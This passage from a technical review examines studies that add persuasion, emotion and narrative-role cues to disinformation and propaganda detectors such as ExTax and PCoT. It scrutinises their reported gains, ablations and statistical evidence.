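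They grouped their features under persuasion, sentiment, message simplicity and argumentation. The persuasion group covers speech style, concreteness and subjectivity, but none of the 23 persuasion techniques. It also includes an average of BERT's token encodings, which is a general text encoding rather than a persuasion cue. The sentiment group includes the emotions that words tend to evoke in readers. For argumentation, they trained a separate BERT to recognise claims and premises in essays.

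| System | F1 on NLP4IF'19 | F1 on SemEval-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned T5 (a Google language model) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| BERT and features, with logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Multi-granularity BERT | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Multi-granularity BERT and features | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The best system beats fine-tuned BERT by 14 points on NLP4IF'19, but the two differ in more than the features. The results do not include the same logistic regression without the features, so the features' share of the gain is unknown. The last two rows are the closest to a matched pair. Multi-granularity BERT, which combines classifiers for text units of different sizes, such as sentences and paragraphs, gained two points on each dataset.

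The ablation also suggests that the features account for less than 14 points. Vorakitphan and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of the four groups with BERT, and every one scored between 0.70 and 0.72, so a single group did almost as well as all four. Either the groups contain much the same information, or most of the score comes from the way the system uses BERT.

Adding the argumentation features to the other three groups slightly lowered the score. Adding features brought no major improvement on a harder task, which was to label the exact words in which each technique appears.

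The result carries over poorly to disinformation because the datasets count a sentence as propaganda if it contains at least one propaganda technique, such as loaded language. A feature that measures charged wording therefore comes close to measuring part of that definition.

*Prta* (2020), which presents a tool for finding these techniques, describes propaganda as "orthogonal" to disinformation because it can be true or false. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), which combines genre, topic and persuasion techniques in a classifier, also treats reliance on persuasion techniques as part of what distinguishes propaganda. Evidence that persuasion features help to detect propaganda therefore shows that they help to recognise rhetoric, not necessarily falsehood. Nikolaidis and colleagues' corpus comparison, in which such features worked better on propaganda than on fake news, is consistent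 with this.

### Persuasive strategies and health claims

In *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation*, Kamali, Romain and colleagues (2024) ran a test with true-or-false labels. They took health claims from MultiFC, a collection of claims and verdicts from fact-checking sites, and found the article behind each claim. After removing claims with mixed verdicts, they had 170 false claims and 71 true ones.

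Their list of strategies is separate from the 23 techniques and comes from a review of research on online health misinformation. It has 12 broad groups, such as emotional appeals, establishing legitimacy and politicising health issues, with finer labels beneath them. A master's student labelled every article, and at least one of two communication professors checked the labels. All three labelled a sample of 25 articles, and their average agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

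The researchers then trained RoBERTa classifiers to predict the labels. They added either these predicted labels or the human ones to the detector's input, next to the claim or article, as text rather than as numbers. They tested two detectors, a fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-4 with no training for the task. The table gives macro F1, with the best result shown where the researchers tried several versions of the predicted labels.

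| Detector and text | Text only | With predicted labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, claim | 0.793 | 0.683 | 0.891 |
| RoBERTa, claim and article | 0.799 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4, claim | 0.791 | 0.681 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4, claim and article | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.933 |

Human labels improved results in every row, while predicted labels worsened them in three rows and made almost no difference in the fourth. When only the claim was available, both models scored 11 points lower.

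The loss for RoBERTa with the full article is harder to interpret because the labels took up part of its 512-token limit. The researchers summarised the articles to make room, so the text changed along with the cues.

The labeller was weak, with a macro F1 of 0.38 on the 12 broad groups and 0.29 on the 30 labels at the next level down. Kamali and colleagues conclude that accurate strategy labels help and noisy ones can hurt, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on labelling errors.

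But the human labels may work well partly because they reflect knowledge of the facts. RoBERTa scored 0.872 with the labels alone, compared with 0.799 with the claim and article alone. To apply the label "wrong cause/effect", for example, an annotator has to judge whether the cause is wrong, which health communication specialists are well placed to do. The scores in the human-label column therefore overstate what even a perfect labeller could contribute by judging rhetoric alone.

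The test set also has only 49 articles, 33 false and 16 true, so each article is worth two points of accuracy. Given the claim and article, GPT-4 classified about 45 correctly without labels and 46 with human labels. The researchers averaged over three runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in training but not the uncertainty from testing on so few articles.

### No separate test for narrative roles

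A comparable test for narrative roles would add hero, villain and victim labels to a text classifier and change nothing else. A variant for conspiracy theories would label the agent acting in secret and the victim. Published experiments of either kind are hard to find, though some may exist in neighbouring fields.

Related studies do not include this test. Otmakhova and Frermann had language models read whole articles and name the type of actor cast as hero, villain and victim, choosing from ten categories such as governments or climate activists. The tasks measure how well a model recognises the roles, not how well it judges whether the article is true.

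*LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) comes closer to detection. A language model filtered more than 1.2 million social media posts, mostly German, and kept those that resembled known manipulation campaigns. An algorithm then sorted these into 41 clusters, and a second model named each cluster's main claim, enemy and manipulative angle. The second model assigned the enemy labels after the filtering, so they could not have improved the filter. The filter also targets manipulative intent, which a factually accurate post can have.

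Luo and colleagues include narrative roles in a detector, but only as six of 17 values that they add all at once. They do not test the detector with emotions and persuasion strategies but without roles, so the roles could account for much of the gain or none of it. Any ranking of the three kinds of cue is therefore incomplete.

### Do stronger encoders need cues less?

If the earlier argument about usable information is right, cues should add less to a stronger encoder. Whether Kamali and colleagues' human labels fit this prediction depends on how the gain is measured. When both models had the claim and the article, the labels added 4.6 points to RoBERTa's score and 2.9 to GPT-4's, which fits. But GPT-4 had less room to improve, and the labels closed 30% of the distance between its score and a perfect one, compared with 23% for RoBERTa. With only 49 articles, neither difference between the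 models is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues' results are also mixed. Adding emotion from both posts and comments helped BERT less than BiGRU on Weibo-20 (1.5 points against 1.6), including when the data were split by date (1.2 against 2.1). On Weibo-16, it helped BERT more (4.3 points against 1.9). Emotion from the post alone also helped BERT more than BiGRU on Weibo-16, but it lowered BERT's performance on both versions of Weibo-20.

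The best feature-based system for detecting propaganda beat fine-tuned BERT by seven points on SemEval-2020, but it beat fine-tuned T5, a stronger model, by only two. The comparison did not include T5 with the features added, so it doesn't show whether they would have improved T5.

The evidence for shrinking gains is therefore weak, partly because labels predicted by a program from the text improve even older encoders so little. A better test would add the same cues to a small and a large encoder, fine-tune both several times on the same data, and test them on at least a thousand texts. It would also need newer models, since the strongest in these experiments, GPT-4, dates from 2023.

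## Combining all three cues in one classifier

ExTax, a detector Luo and colleagues described in May 2026, feeds persuasion strategies, emotions and narrative roles to a single classifier. It also has its own pooling method, an attention module and extra trainable vectors, any of which could explain part of its 3.1-point lead over a text-only RoBERTa-large.

### Four models vote on 17 labels

No large corpus has human labels for all three kinds of cue, so Luo and colleagues use labels from four language models. Each model receives three prompts per text, one for each kind of cue, and outputs yes or no for every category. That makes 12 requests per text, or about 110,000 for the 9,163 texts in the two COVID-19 datasets that supply the training data.

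Every category therefore gets four votes. If $p$ is the share of "yes" votes, the binary entropy

$$H = -\left[p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

measures how far the models disagree. It is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. The training target for the category is

$$y = p(1-\alpha H) + 0.5\,\alpha H,$$

which pulls the vote towards the neutral value 0.5 in proportion to the disagreement. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull, and its value in ExTax is 0.1896.

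Suppose three of the four models find fear in the Greenmoor post. Then $p = 0.75$, $H \approx 0.811$ and $\alpha H \approx 0.154$, so

$$y \approx 0.75 \times 0.846 + 0.5 \times 0.154 \approx 0.71.$$

With four voters there are only five possible results. The last column gives an invented example of each for the same post.

| "Yes" votes | Plain average | Target after smoothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
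| 4 | 1 | 1 | Attack on reputation |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | Fear |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Anxiety |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Altruistic catalyst (Holt as martyr) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Hope |

The smoothing changes the labels very little. It leaves unanimous votes and even splits (0.5) unchanged and moves a three-to-one vote by 0.04. Almost all the softening comes from averaging the four models. Luo and colleagues credit the entropy formula with making the labels more robust, but their experiments add the averaging and the formula together, so there is no evidence that the formula itself helps.

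### From labels to a verdict

ExTax encodes a text as a weighted average of the token vectors from its frozen RoBERTa-large, with one trainable weight per position. Apart from a rescaling for length, the fifth token gets the same weight whether it is "the" or "poisoning". This kind of pooling can therefore learn to weight openings more heavily than endings, but not charged words more heavily than neutral ones.

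Three small networks then turn the text encoding into six persuasion probabilities, five emotion probabilities and six role probabilities. For a category with target $y$ and predicted probability $\hat{y}$, training minimises

$$-\left[y\log\hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\right],$$

which is lowest when $\hat{y} = y$. For fear in the Greenmoor post, the emotion network should therefore learn to output about 0.71. Once the networks have learnt their task, the detector no longer needs the four language models, and it runs on one consumer graphics card.

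The second stage combines the 17 cue probabilities with the text. Another small network reduces each token's 1,024 numbers to 17. ExTax then uses four lists of 17 numbers as queries for attention over the tokens. One list holds the cue probabilities. Training sets the numbers in the other three, which Luo and colleagues call prompt vectors, and they are the same for every text. The attention has three heads, or parallel copies, of sizes 6, 5 and 6, to match the three kinds of cue. For each query, the three heads produce 17 numbers in total, which ExTax adds to the query. A weighted sum merges the four resulting lists into one, and a final small network turns that into a verdict.

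The matching sizes alone cannot dedicate each head to one kind of cue, contrary to what Luo and colleagues argue. Each head's query is a projection of the whole 17-number list, so the six-number "persuasion" head can draw on anger as easily as on attacks. The 17 numbers for each token also have no fixed meaning, because the training objective for the cue labels applies only to the three first-stage networks. It doesn't tie a token's fourth number to distraction, the fourth strategy. The cue probabilities are the only second-stage numbers with a defined meaning, and they make up one of the four queries. The other three queries can pick up anything in the text that separates the classes.

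### The scores

Luo and colleagues trained ExTax on two COVID-19 datasets: CoAID, which mixes news articles and social media posts, and ECTF, which contains only tweets. They tested it on held-out parts of both and on articles from three datasets not used in training: 499 from ISOT, which contains articles from mainstream news and unreliable websites, 499 from MultiDis and 359 from EUDisinfo.

They ran seven other detectors on the same tests. The table gives macro F1, with the standard deviation over repeated runs for the most relevant systems.

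| System | What it does | Overall | Posts | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExTax | Joins 17 cues to RoBERTa-large | 0.846 ± 0.011 | 0.955 ± 0.003 | 0.797 ± 0.018 |
| RAEmoLLM | Shows a language model a labelled example with similar emotion | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.798 |
| PCoT | Prompts language models with persuasion knowledge | 0.822 ± 0.020 | 0.768 ± 0.007 | 0.844 ± 0.027 |
| RoBERTa-large | Classifies the text alone | 0.814 ± 0.028 | 0.927 ± 0.016 | 0.758 ± 0.042 |
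| FACTUAL | Corrects a language model's biases with altered copies of the text | 0.756 | 0.643 | 0.803 |
| MSynFD | Adds sentence structure to BERT | 0.734 | 0.889 | 0.638 |
| DRES | Chooses among simple classifiers based on word frequencies | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0.619 |
| DYNAMO | Checks claims against a small knowledge base | 0.668 | 0.574 | 0.694 |

ExTax scores highest overall and on posts, while PCoT leads on articles by almost five points. Luo and colleagues call ExTax the runner-up on articles, but it is fourth in their table, behind FACTUAL and RAEmoLLM. Less than a point separates ExTax, FACTUAL and RAEmoLLM, so their order means little.

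They read the fall in DRES from 0.945 on posts to 0.619 on articles as an effect of genre, but a change of topic could explain it equally well. Every test post comes from CoAID or ECTF, the datasets that supplied the training texts, while 1,357 of the test articles come from collections not used in training and deal mostly with politics.

DRES uses only word frequencies but scores within a point of ExTax on the COVID-19 posts. Vocabulary alone is almost enough to classify these posts, which leaves little for the cues to add.

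Luo and colleagues tested most of the rival systems in simplified form. They replaced MSynFD's sentence parser with a window of neighbouring words and trained it on at most 2,000 texts. They built DYNAMO's initial knowledge base from up to ten records, and FACTUAL comes from research on detecting a writer's stance. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the original systems perform. They treated PCoT better, using its published code and reporting the best of three prompting strategies.

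The relevant comparison for the cues is with RoBERTa-large, which ExTax beats by 3.1 points overall, 2.8 on posts and 3.8 on articles. Luo and colleagues ran each system three times. With so few runs and a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the baseline, a 95% confidence interval for the overall gain runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 9. ExTax scored higher in both genres, which is some evidence of a real gain, but three more runs could halve or double the estimate. They also don't specify whether they froze the baseline's encoder, and freezing it would have made the baseline easier to beat.

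### Do the cues produce the gain?

The ablation in the same paper adds the parts of ExTax one at a time. Each row reports a single run, and all runs use the same random seed.

| Version | Disinformation caught | Reliable texts passed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa and a small classifier | 59.5% | 93.1% | 0.779 |
| Plus the cues, through attention | 60.4% | 94.2% | 0.790 |
| Plus position-weighted pooling | 67.9% | 89.7% | 0.797 |
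| Plus four models' votes, smoothed | 71.3% | 90.0% | 0.814 |
| Plus one learned prompt vector | 51.7% | 95.5% | 0.754 |
| Two vectors | 75.1% | 95.2% | 0.864 |
| Three vectors (full system) | 80.6% | 88.2% | 0.842 |

The second row adds both the cues and the attention module that carries them, and the score rises by 1.1 points. The full system's score varies by about that much from one run to the next.

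The score changes far more with the number of prompt vectors, which have no connection to persuasion, emotion or roles, than with the cues. Adding one vector lowers the score to 0.754, below the version without any cues, and adding a second raises it to 0.864. Either the number of vectors really makes an 11-point difference, in which case the architecture dominates the result, or single runs of this system vary by that much. In both cases, a 1.1-point gain in the same table is not evidence that the cues help.

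Luo and colleagues chose three vectors over two to get similar accuracy on both classes, although two vectors give a slightly higher average accuracy across the classes (85.1% against 84.4%). They also justify the choice with figures from the test data, which should not be used to make design decisions. The choice lowered the reported score, but the test data may have guided other choices too.

This table probably uses an unlucky seed for the baseline. RoBERTa with a small classifier scores 0.779 here, but RoBERTa-large averages 0.814 over three seeds in the main comparison. If the two are the same system, ExTax leads by 6.3 points on this seed and by an average of 1.5 on the other two.

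Part of the improvement may also come from the detector flagging texts more readily. The full system catches many more false texts than the first version, but it also wrongly flags 11.8% of reliable ones instead of 6.9%. In a feed of 1,000 texts with 50 pieces of disinformation, the first version would catch about 30 and raise 65 false alarms, while the full system would catch 40 and raise 112. A fact-checker would have to read 47 more reliable texts to find 10 more false ones. Lowering the plain classifier's threshold would make a similar trade-off. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUC, would show how much of the gain isn't due to this trade-off, but the paper doesn't report one.

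The comparison of label sources also suggests that label quality matters little, since detection was about as good with Grok's labels, which the cue networks reproduced worst, as with any others. ExTax predicts the cues from the same RoBERTa output that the classifier reads, so the cues add no new information about the text. The cue networks do get outside information during training, from the language models' judgements of several thousand texts. These judgements steer the networks towards features they might not have learned from the true-or-false labels alone. This kind of help is plausible with a frozen encoder and narrow training data, but Luo and colleagues did not run the scrambled-label control that would test it.

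They also didn't remove one kind of cue at a time. A proper test would cover all eight combinations of cues, from none to all three. If runs vary by 1.1 points, it takes about 19 runs of each version to detect a one-point difference reliably, or roughly 150 in all, which is feasible for a system that trains on one graphics card.

### What the cue profiles explain

Luo and colleagues value ExTax for its explanations as well as its scores. For each text, it outputs the 17 probabilities, which a moderator could read alongside the verdict. To support the value of these explanations, the researchers present the distribution of cues across the five datasets and two worked cases.

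In the pooled data, disinformation attacks reputations, simplifies, uses manipulative wording, and appeals to anger and fear more often than reliable news does. It also casts more actors as "deceptive subversives" (conspirators, deceivers, traitors and the like) or "institutional toxins" (the corrupt and the incompetent), while reliable news has more "ethical stabilizers", such as guardians and peacemakers. Attacks on reputation tend to appear with appeals to anger and fear, while justification often appears in texts with no emotional appeal. Many reliable texts have no cues at all.

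Modzelewski and colleagues found that these three persuasion strategies correlated best with disinformation, and Luo and colleagues present this as corroboration. But both studies used the same five datasets and the same persuasion prompt, so the agreement shows that four newer language models label these texts much as five older ones did. Evidence from other texts would be more useful. The finding on roles is newer, since hardly anyone else has compared narrative roles in true and false texts on this scale.

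These distributions describe the language models' labels, at least in Luo and colleagues' charts of how the cues co-occur. The classifier uses the small networks' rough approximations of those labels, so the charts show how GPT-5 mini and the other language models labeled the datasets more than what drives ExTax's verdicts. Pooling all five datasets also mixes rhetoric with topic. The false articles in ISOT come from unreliable websites that write about politics, and much of their anger may be common to partisan political writing in general.

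#### A tweet about a vaccine

The first case is the pandemic tweet, which ExTax correctly classifies as disinformation. It labels the tweet's persuasion techniques as justification, call and manipulative wording, its emotions as hope and sadness, and its narrative roles as deceptive subversives and marginalized sufferers. The "hope" label may only reflect the tweet's opening hashtag.

Justification and call are poor evidence, since neither correlated much with disinformation in the tests by Modzelewski and colleagues. The deceiver label is puzzling because no person or group deceives anyone in the part of the tweet that Luo and colleagues quote. The word "misinformation" in that part may have triggered the label. This profile alone gives little reason to call the tweet false, so the verdict probably rests on something else. The quoted part also contains no complete claim to fact-check.

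#### An article about a tweet

In the second case the profile fits the text well. The news article mocks Donald Trump at length, under a headline that he "gets CRUSHED" by Americans after a New Year's Eve tweet. ExTax finds attack on reputation, justification, simplification, manipulative wording, anger and all three groups of antagonists.

Most readers would describe the article the same way after reading only the headline. Luo and colleagues conclude that the disinformation signal comes from the combination of aggressive persuasion, anger and negative roles, but they point to no false statement in the article. A hostile but factually accurate column would have the same profile. Because all three antagonist groups are present, the role labels show that the article has villains but don't identify them. The classifier doesn't output any names or phrases. The language models write a short explanation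 for each label they assign, such as how a post might make readers afraid, but those explanations exist only in the training stage.

Both cases are disinformation that ExTax classified correctly. A reliable article that it wrongly flagged would be a better test of the profiles' value, because a moderator needs to notice when the detector is wrong. It is also unclear how much the verdict depends on the profile. If replacing one text's 17 numbers with another's left the verdict unchanged, the profile would describe the text without explaining the verdict.

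Spitale and Germani avoid this problem because their classifier's only inputs are its 19 scores, so anybody can calculate exactly how much each one contributed to a verdict. FakeSpotter also prints a caution index, which averages three warning signs: scores that change between the three rounds of labelling, signs of irony, and a gap between the classifier's verdict and the language model's direct judgement. The 29 of 153 test texts in the two middle bands of its risk scale had a higher error rate than the rest. The drawback of this design is that FakeSpotter has no text encoding to use when the scores are poor.

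### Other classifiers with more than one kind of cue

Few other systems join several kinds of cue to a text encoding, and none of those below has all three.

In the best-designed experiment, George, Ahrens and colleagues (2024, *Conspiracy Detection Beyond Text*) trained four versions of a RoBERTa classifier to detect conspiracy theories in tweets about climate change, COVID-19 and Jeffrey Epstein. One version used the text alone, and the others added the emotion the tweet expresses, its moral frames, or both. Moral frames describe a text in terms of values and their violation, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. They are closely related to narrative roles, since a text about cheating usually portrays someone as a cheat.

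Conspiracy tweets expressed more anger and used the cheating frame more often, while other tweets expressed more joy and used the care and harm frames more. George and colleagues report that adding emotions and moral frames improved the classifier, but the dataset was small. They could retrieve only 1,558 of the 3,100 tweets in the original dataset and held out a tenth for testing, so a gain of three points would amount to about five tweets.

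The moral-frame labels may also be unreliable. The labeller's F1 was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all ten values, which is surprisingly high for such a subjective judgement. One likely reason is that 2,041 of the 3,927 items in its data are single keywords from a dictionary of moral terms, and putting "cruelty" under harm is much easier than labelling a sarcastic tweet.

The harm frame was more common in ordinary tweets than in conspiracy tweets, so mentions of victims do not identify a conspiracy theory. For a 2026 competition, organisers marked five elements of a conspiracy story in more than 4,100 Reddit posts: the actor, the action, the effect, the evidence and the victim. Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* that posts without any conspiracy theory can contain all five. One such post is ordinary news, reporting that Germany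 upset other EU members by securing a disproportionate share of the bloc's vaccines, yet it has an actor, a victim and even evidence. According to Marhoefer and colleagues, the difference is mostly in the framing and the writer's attitude to evidence. A yes-or-no label for whether a text contains a victim, like the ones in ExTax, cannot capture that.

Marhoefer and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa-large model to find the five narrative roles and another to classify whole posts, and they kept the two separate. The classifier, using the text alone, had a weighted F1 of 0.769 on 608 test posts (an average that counts the larger class more heavily). The role finder was weak, with a macro F1 of 0.225, and did best on actors (0.368) and victims (0.277). They suggest feeding the roles to the classifier in future work. Predicted roles this inaccurate would probably help little, but the competition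 data also include human role labels for the same posts. Adding those labels to the classifier would show the most that perfect role labels could contribute. This experiment has not yet been done for disinformation.

*Decoding Disinformation* (2025) presents X-FRAME, a much larger system that combines XLM-RoBERTa with measures of sentiment, subjectivity, readability and sensationalism (counts of exclamation marks, question marks and words in capitals). On 286,260 texts merged from eight datasets, its accuracy was 86%, higher than with the text or the features alone. Accuracy was 97% on formal news and 72% on social media.

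The same set of features includes the source's name and web address, the speaker's political party and the share of the speaker's past statements that fact-checkers rated at least half true. In ISOT, one of the eight datasets, the source alone can largely reveal whether an article is labeled fake, so the gain over the text-only version can't be credited to emotional or sensational style. The labels are also uneven. In one dataset, an article that disagrees with a headline counts as fake, and one on an unrelated subject counts as real.

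*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* describes a smaller system with more relevant cues. It combines a fastText encoding with counts of the 23 persuasion techniques, the genre (reporting, opinion or satire) and one of nine topics. fastText is an older method that gives each word the same numbers in every context. The system classifies English articles as propaganda or mainstream, using 3,219 from pro-Russian propaganda sites and 1,004 mainstream ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on a random split and on three test sets with unfamiliar kinds of source.

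| Version | Random | New sources | New political leaning | Lower credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.45 | 20.54 | 79.45 | 20.54 |
| Text, genre, topic and 23 techniques | 78.08 | 79.45 | 69.86 | 79.45 |
| Text, genre, topic and 6 strategies | 79.45 | 34.24 | 67.12 | 56.16 |

On average the version with all the features is almost 27 points more accurate than the text-only one, which the paper presents as a gain in robustness, but the text-only scores are those of a classifier that gives every article in a test set the same label. Where the text-only classifier's accuracy is 79.45%, its F1 is 88.54, which is what calling every article propaganda would give on test sets where 79.45% of the articles are propaganda. Where its accuracy is 20.54%, its F1 is zero, which is what calling every article reliable would give.

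The baseline learnt nothing useful in any of the four tests. Always predicting "propaganda" would give an average accuracy of 79.45%, compared with 76.7% for the version with all the features. The text can be classified, since a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 99.7% on the same English articles in earlier work, using a random split. That score may be due in large part to the house styles of a few websites, but it still shows that a working text-only baseline would have been very hard to beat on familiar sources.

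## Giving language models persuasion knowledge in the prompt

Most of the classifiers described so far learnt from labelled texts, and several probably learnt features of particular websites instead of the signs of a falsehood. A large language model can judge a text without this training, so researchers can put what they know about persuasion into the prompt. In this *zero-shot* set-up, the prompt contains no labelled examples from which the model could pick up one dataset's quirks. Ablations are also easy, because researchers can remove a piece of knowledge by deleting some lines.

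### Describe the persuasion, then judge the text

PCoT, short for Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought, calls the same model twice. In the first stage the model $M$ receives the text $T$, a role to play $I_P$, knowledge about persuasion $K_P$ and instructions $G_P$. It returns an analysis

$$A_T = M(T, I_P, K_P, G_P)$$

with a yes or no for each of the six persuasion strategies and an explanation of each answer. $K_P$ contains short definitions of the strategies and of the techniques that belong to them. In the second stage the model receives the text again, together with its own analysis, a new role and new instructions, and answers yes or no to whether the text contains disinformation:

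$$Y_T = M(T, I_D, A_T, G_D).$$

For the Greenmoor post, the first stage might return "yes" for attack on reputation, justification, call and manipulative wording, with a sentence about each. The second stage would then receive the post and this list, but the model is never given any evidence about the water.

Modzelewski and colleagues tested PCoT on five models, all released in 2024: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a few hundred texts from each of the five datasets on which Luo and colleagues later tested ExTax. The articles from MultiDis and EUDisinfo date from 2024 onwards. They ran each of three existing prompts with and without the persuasion analysis. One prompt is a plain instruction, another asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the longest spells out several kinds of reasoning.

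The table gives F1 averaged over the five models and three prompts. The last column is the F1 of a detector that flags every text as disinformation, calculated from the share of disinformation in each group.

| Texts | Without PCoT | With PCoT | Gain in points | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.711 | 0.815 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
| Articles | 0.715 | 0.842 | 12.7 | 0.50 |
| Posts | 0.700 | 0.758 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
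| Published before 2024 | 0.705 | 0.803 | 9.8 | 0.56 |
| Published from 2024 onwards | 0.721 | 0.838 | 11.7 | 0.45 |

PCoT raised the overall score in all 15 combinations of model and prompt. Each increase was significant at the 1% level on McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the texts that only one of them gets right.

The gain on articles was more than twice the gain on posts. Modzelewski and colleagues attribute this to longer texts containing more persuasion. Topic could also play a part, since every post in the test is about COVID-19 and most of the articles are not.

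The result for texts from 2024 onwards is reassuring because the training data of all five models ended in 2023. That data cannot have included these stories, though it may have included older versions of the same narratives. The gain on these texts does not show that PCoT works better on new material, because they are all articles and the gain on articles in general was slightly larger.

The average gain also depends heavily on the prompt that PCoT has to beat. These are the scores averaged over the five models.

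| Prompt | Without PCoT | With PCoT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.703 | 0.818 | 11.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.685 | 0.812 | 12.8 |
| Several kinds of reasoning | 0.745 | 0.814 | 6.9 |

With PCoT, the choice of prompt makes little difference. Each model's scores on the three prompts are within three points of one another, whereas Claude 3 Haiku's scores without PCoT span 19 points. PCoT raised that model's score by almost 19 points with the step-by-step prompt, which had done badly without it, but by only 1.5 with the longest prompt. Part of the published gain of 10.4 points therefore comes from improving on weak prompts, and the gain over a good prompt is probably closer to seven points.

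### How much of the gain needs the taxonomy

Modzelewski and colleagues removed parts of PCoT to see what each contributes.

| Version | Mean F1 | Points above the ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.711 | – |
| One prompt that analyses persuasion and judges at once | 0.765 | 5.4 |
| Two stages, with only a general definition of persuasion | 0.791 | 8.0 |
| Two stages, six strategies, labels without explanations | 0.799 | 8.8 |
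| Two stages, six strategies, labels with explanations (full PCoT) | 0.815 | 10.4 |

The version with a general definition produces about three-quarters of the gain without mentioning the six strategies. The taxonomy of strategies and techniques adds another 2.4 points on average, but the amount varies by model. It adds 5.3 points for Claude 3 Haiku, a little under three for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and nothing for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. Writing explanations did help Llama 3.1 8B, adding 2.9 points, compared with only 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

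None of these versions shows whether persuasion is the right subject for the extra step. A model that writes an analysis before its verdict processes the text for longer, whatever the analysis is about. The missing control would use two stages with a neutral first task, such as summarising the text or listing its checkable claims.

Chain-of-Verification comes closest to that control. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and then revises, without any mention of persuasion. With Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.835 against PCoT's 0.843. It trailed PCoT by three to seven points with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and scored only 0.441 with Claude 3 Haiku. Extra steps that don't concern persuasion can thus bring much of the benefit, but less reliably. Leite and colleagues' credibility questions also beat a single direct question, and their strongest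 signals mostly concerned sourcing.

A further breakdown separates the texts in which a model found at least one persuasion strategy from those in which it found none.

| Texts | Without PCoT | With PCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Some persuasion found | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| No persuasion found | 0.368 | 0.392 |

The drop in the bottom row is partly due to disinformation being rarer among those texts. The models found persuasion more often in disinformation than in credible texts, so only about 13% of the texts where they found none are disinformation, compared with 41% of the others. F1 falls as the class it measures becomes rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A detector that caught 88% of disinformation and wrongly flagged 13% of credible texts in both groups would score 0.85 on the persuasive texts and 0.65 on the rest.

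The rarity of disinformation does not explain the remaining gap of about 25 points. With or without PCoT, these models have trouble detecting plainly written falsehoods. Claude 3 Haiku even did worse with PCoT, falling from 0.295 to 0.177, perhaps because six "no" answers in the analysis make a text look free of disinformation.

### Reruns on newer models

Modzelewski and colleagues also ran two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini and o3-mini. Both scored 0.770 without PCoT, below even the small Llama model with it (0.791). But GPT-4o mini scored 0.765 with a step-by-step prompt, so the comparison mainly suggests that longer general reasoning helped little here. They didn't test whether giving the reasoning models persuasion knowledge would improve their scores.

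Reruns of PCoT on models from 2025 or 2026, with and without the persuasion step, are hard to find. The nearest substitute is a paper from the same group. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski et al., 2026) keeps the two stages but replaces persuasion with malicious intent. The model first decides whether a text pursues any of five aims, such as discrediting public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. It then judges whether the text is disinformation, given that analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent.

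They used the same three prompts and four of the same five datasets. Mean F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778. As with PCoT, the gain was larger on articles (0.731 to 0.805) than on posts (0.686 to 0.720). Three of the five models date from 2025: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Their F1 rose by 6.6 points on average, against 5.5 for the two older models, so the guided first step helped the newer models at least as much.

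The comparison gives less evidence about which kind of knowledge matters. GPT-4o mini gained 7.5 points from the intent analysis and 7.6 from the persuasion analysis, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 3.5 from intent and 10.9 from persuasion. Intent is also closely tied to the disinformation label. The annotators of the new dataset looked for malicious intent only in articles they had already judged to be disinformation, and they found at least one of the five aims in nearly all of them, so a model that answers "yes" to one of the intent questions has almost classified the article as disinformation already.

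Two recent studies by other researchers have tested PCoT. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, it performed best on articles but fell behind other methods on posts. They did not run the same language model without the persuasion step, so their results don't show how much that step adds.

PCoT performed poorly in the other test. In *The Tag is the Signal*, Wang, Vu and Singhal (2026) ran it on Telegram messages and compared it with a plain prompt to GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives macro F1.

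| Telegram messages | Plain prompt | PCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Linking to websites absent from the training data | 0.650 | 0.467 |
| From channels absent from the training data | 0.662 | 0.632 |
| Without links, labelled by hand | 0.822 | 0.685 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that PCoT works poorly on short messages. Its smaller gain on posts is consistent with this, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of PCoT. The plain prompt returned a probability, and the researchers tuned its cut-off on training data, whereas they mapped PCoT's fake-or-real answers directly to high and low risk. The labels in the top two rows also come from ratings of the websites that messages link to, so a true message that links to an unreliable site counts as high-risk. The hand-labelled messages, on which PCoT trailed by 14 points, do not have this labelling problem.

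### A briefing with and without a reminder

All of these experiments score yes-or-no verdicts, which don't show small shifts in how strongly a model believes a text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, by Guo, Ye and colleagues, measures belief on a scale from 1 to 7 and reports results for true and false claims separately.

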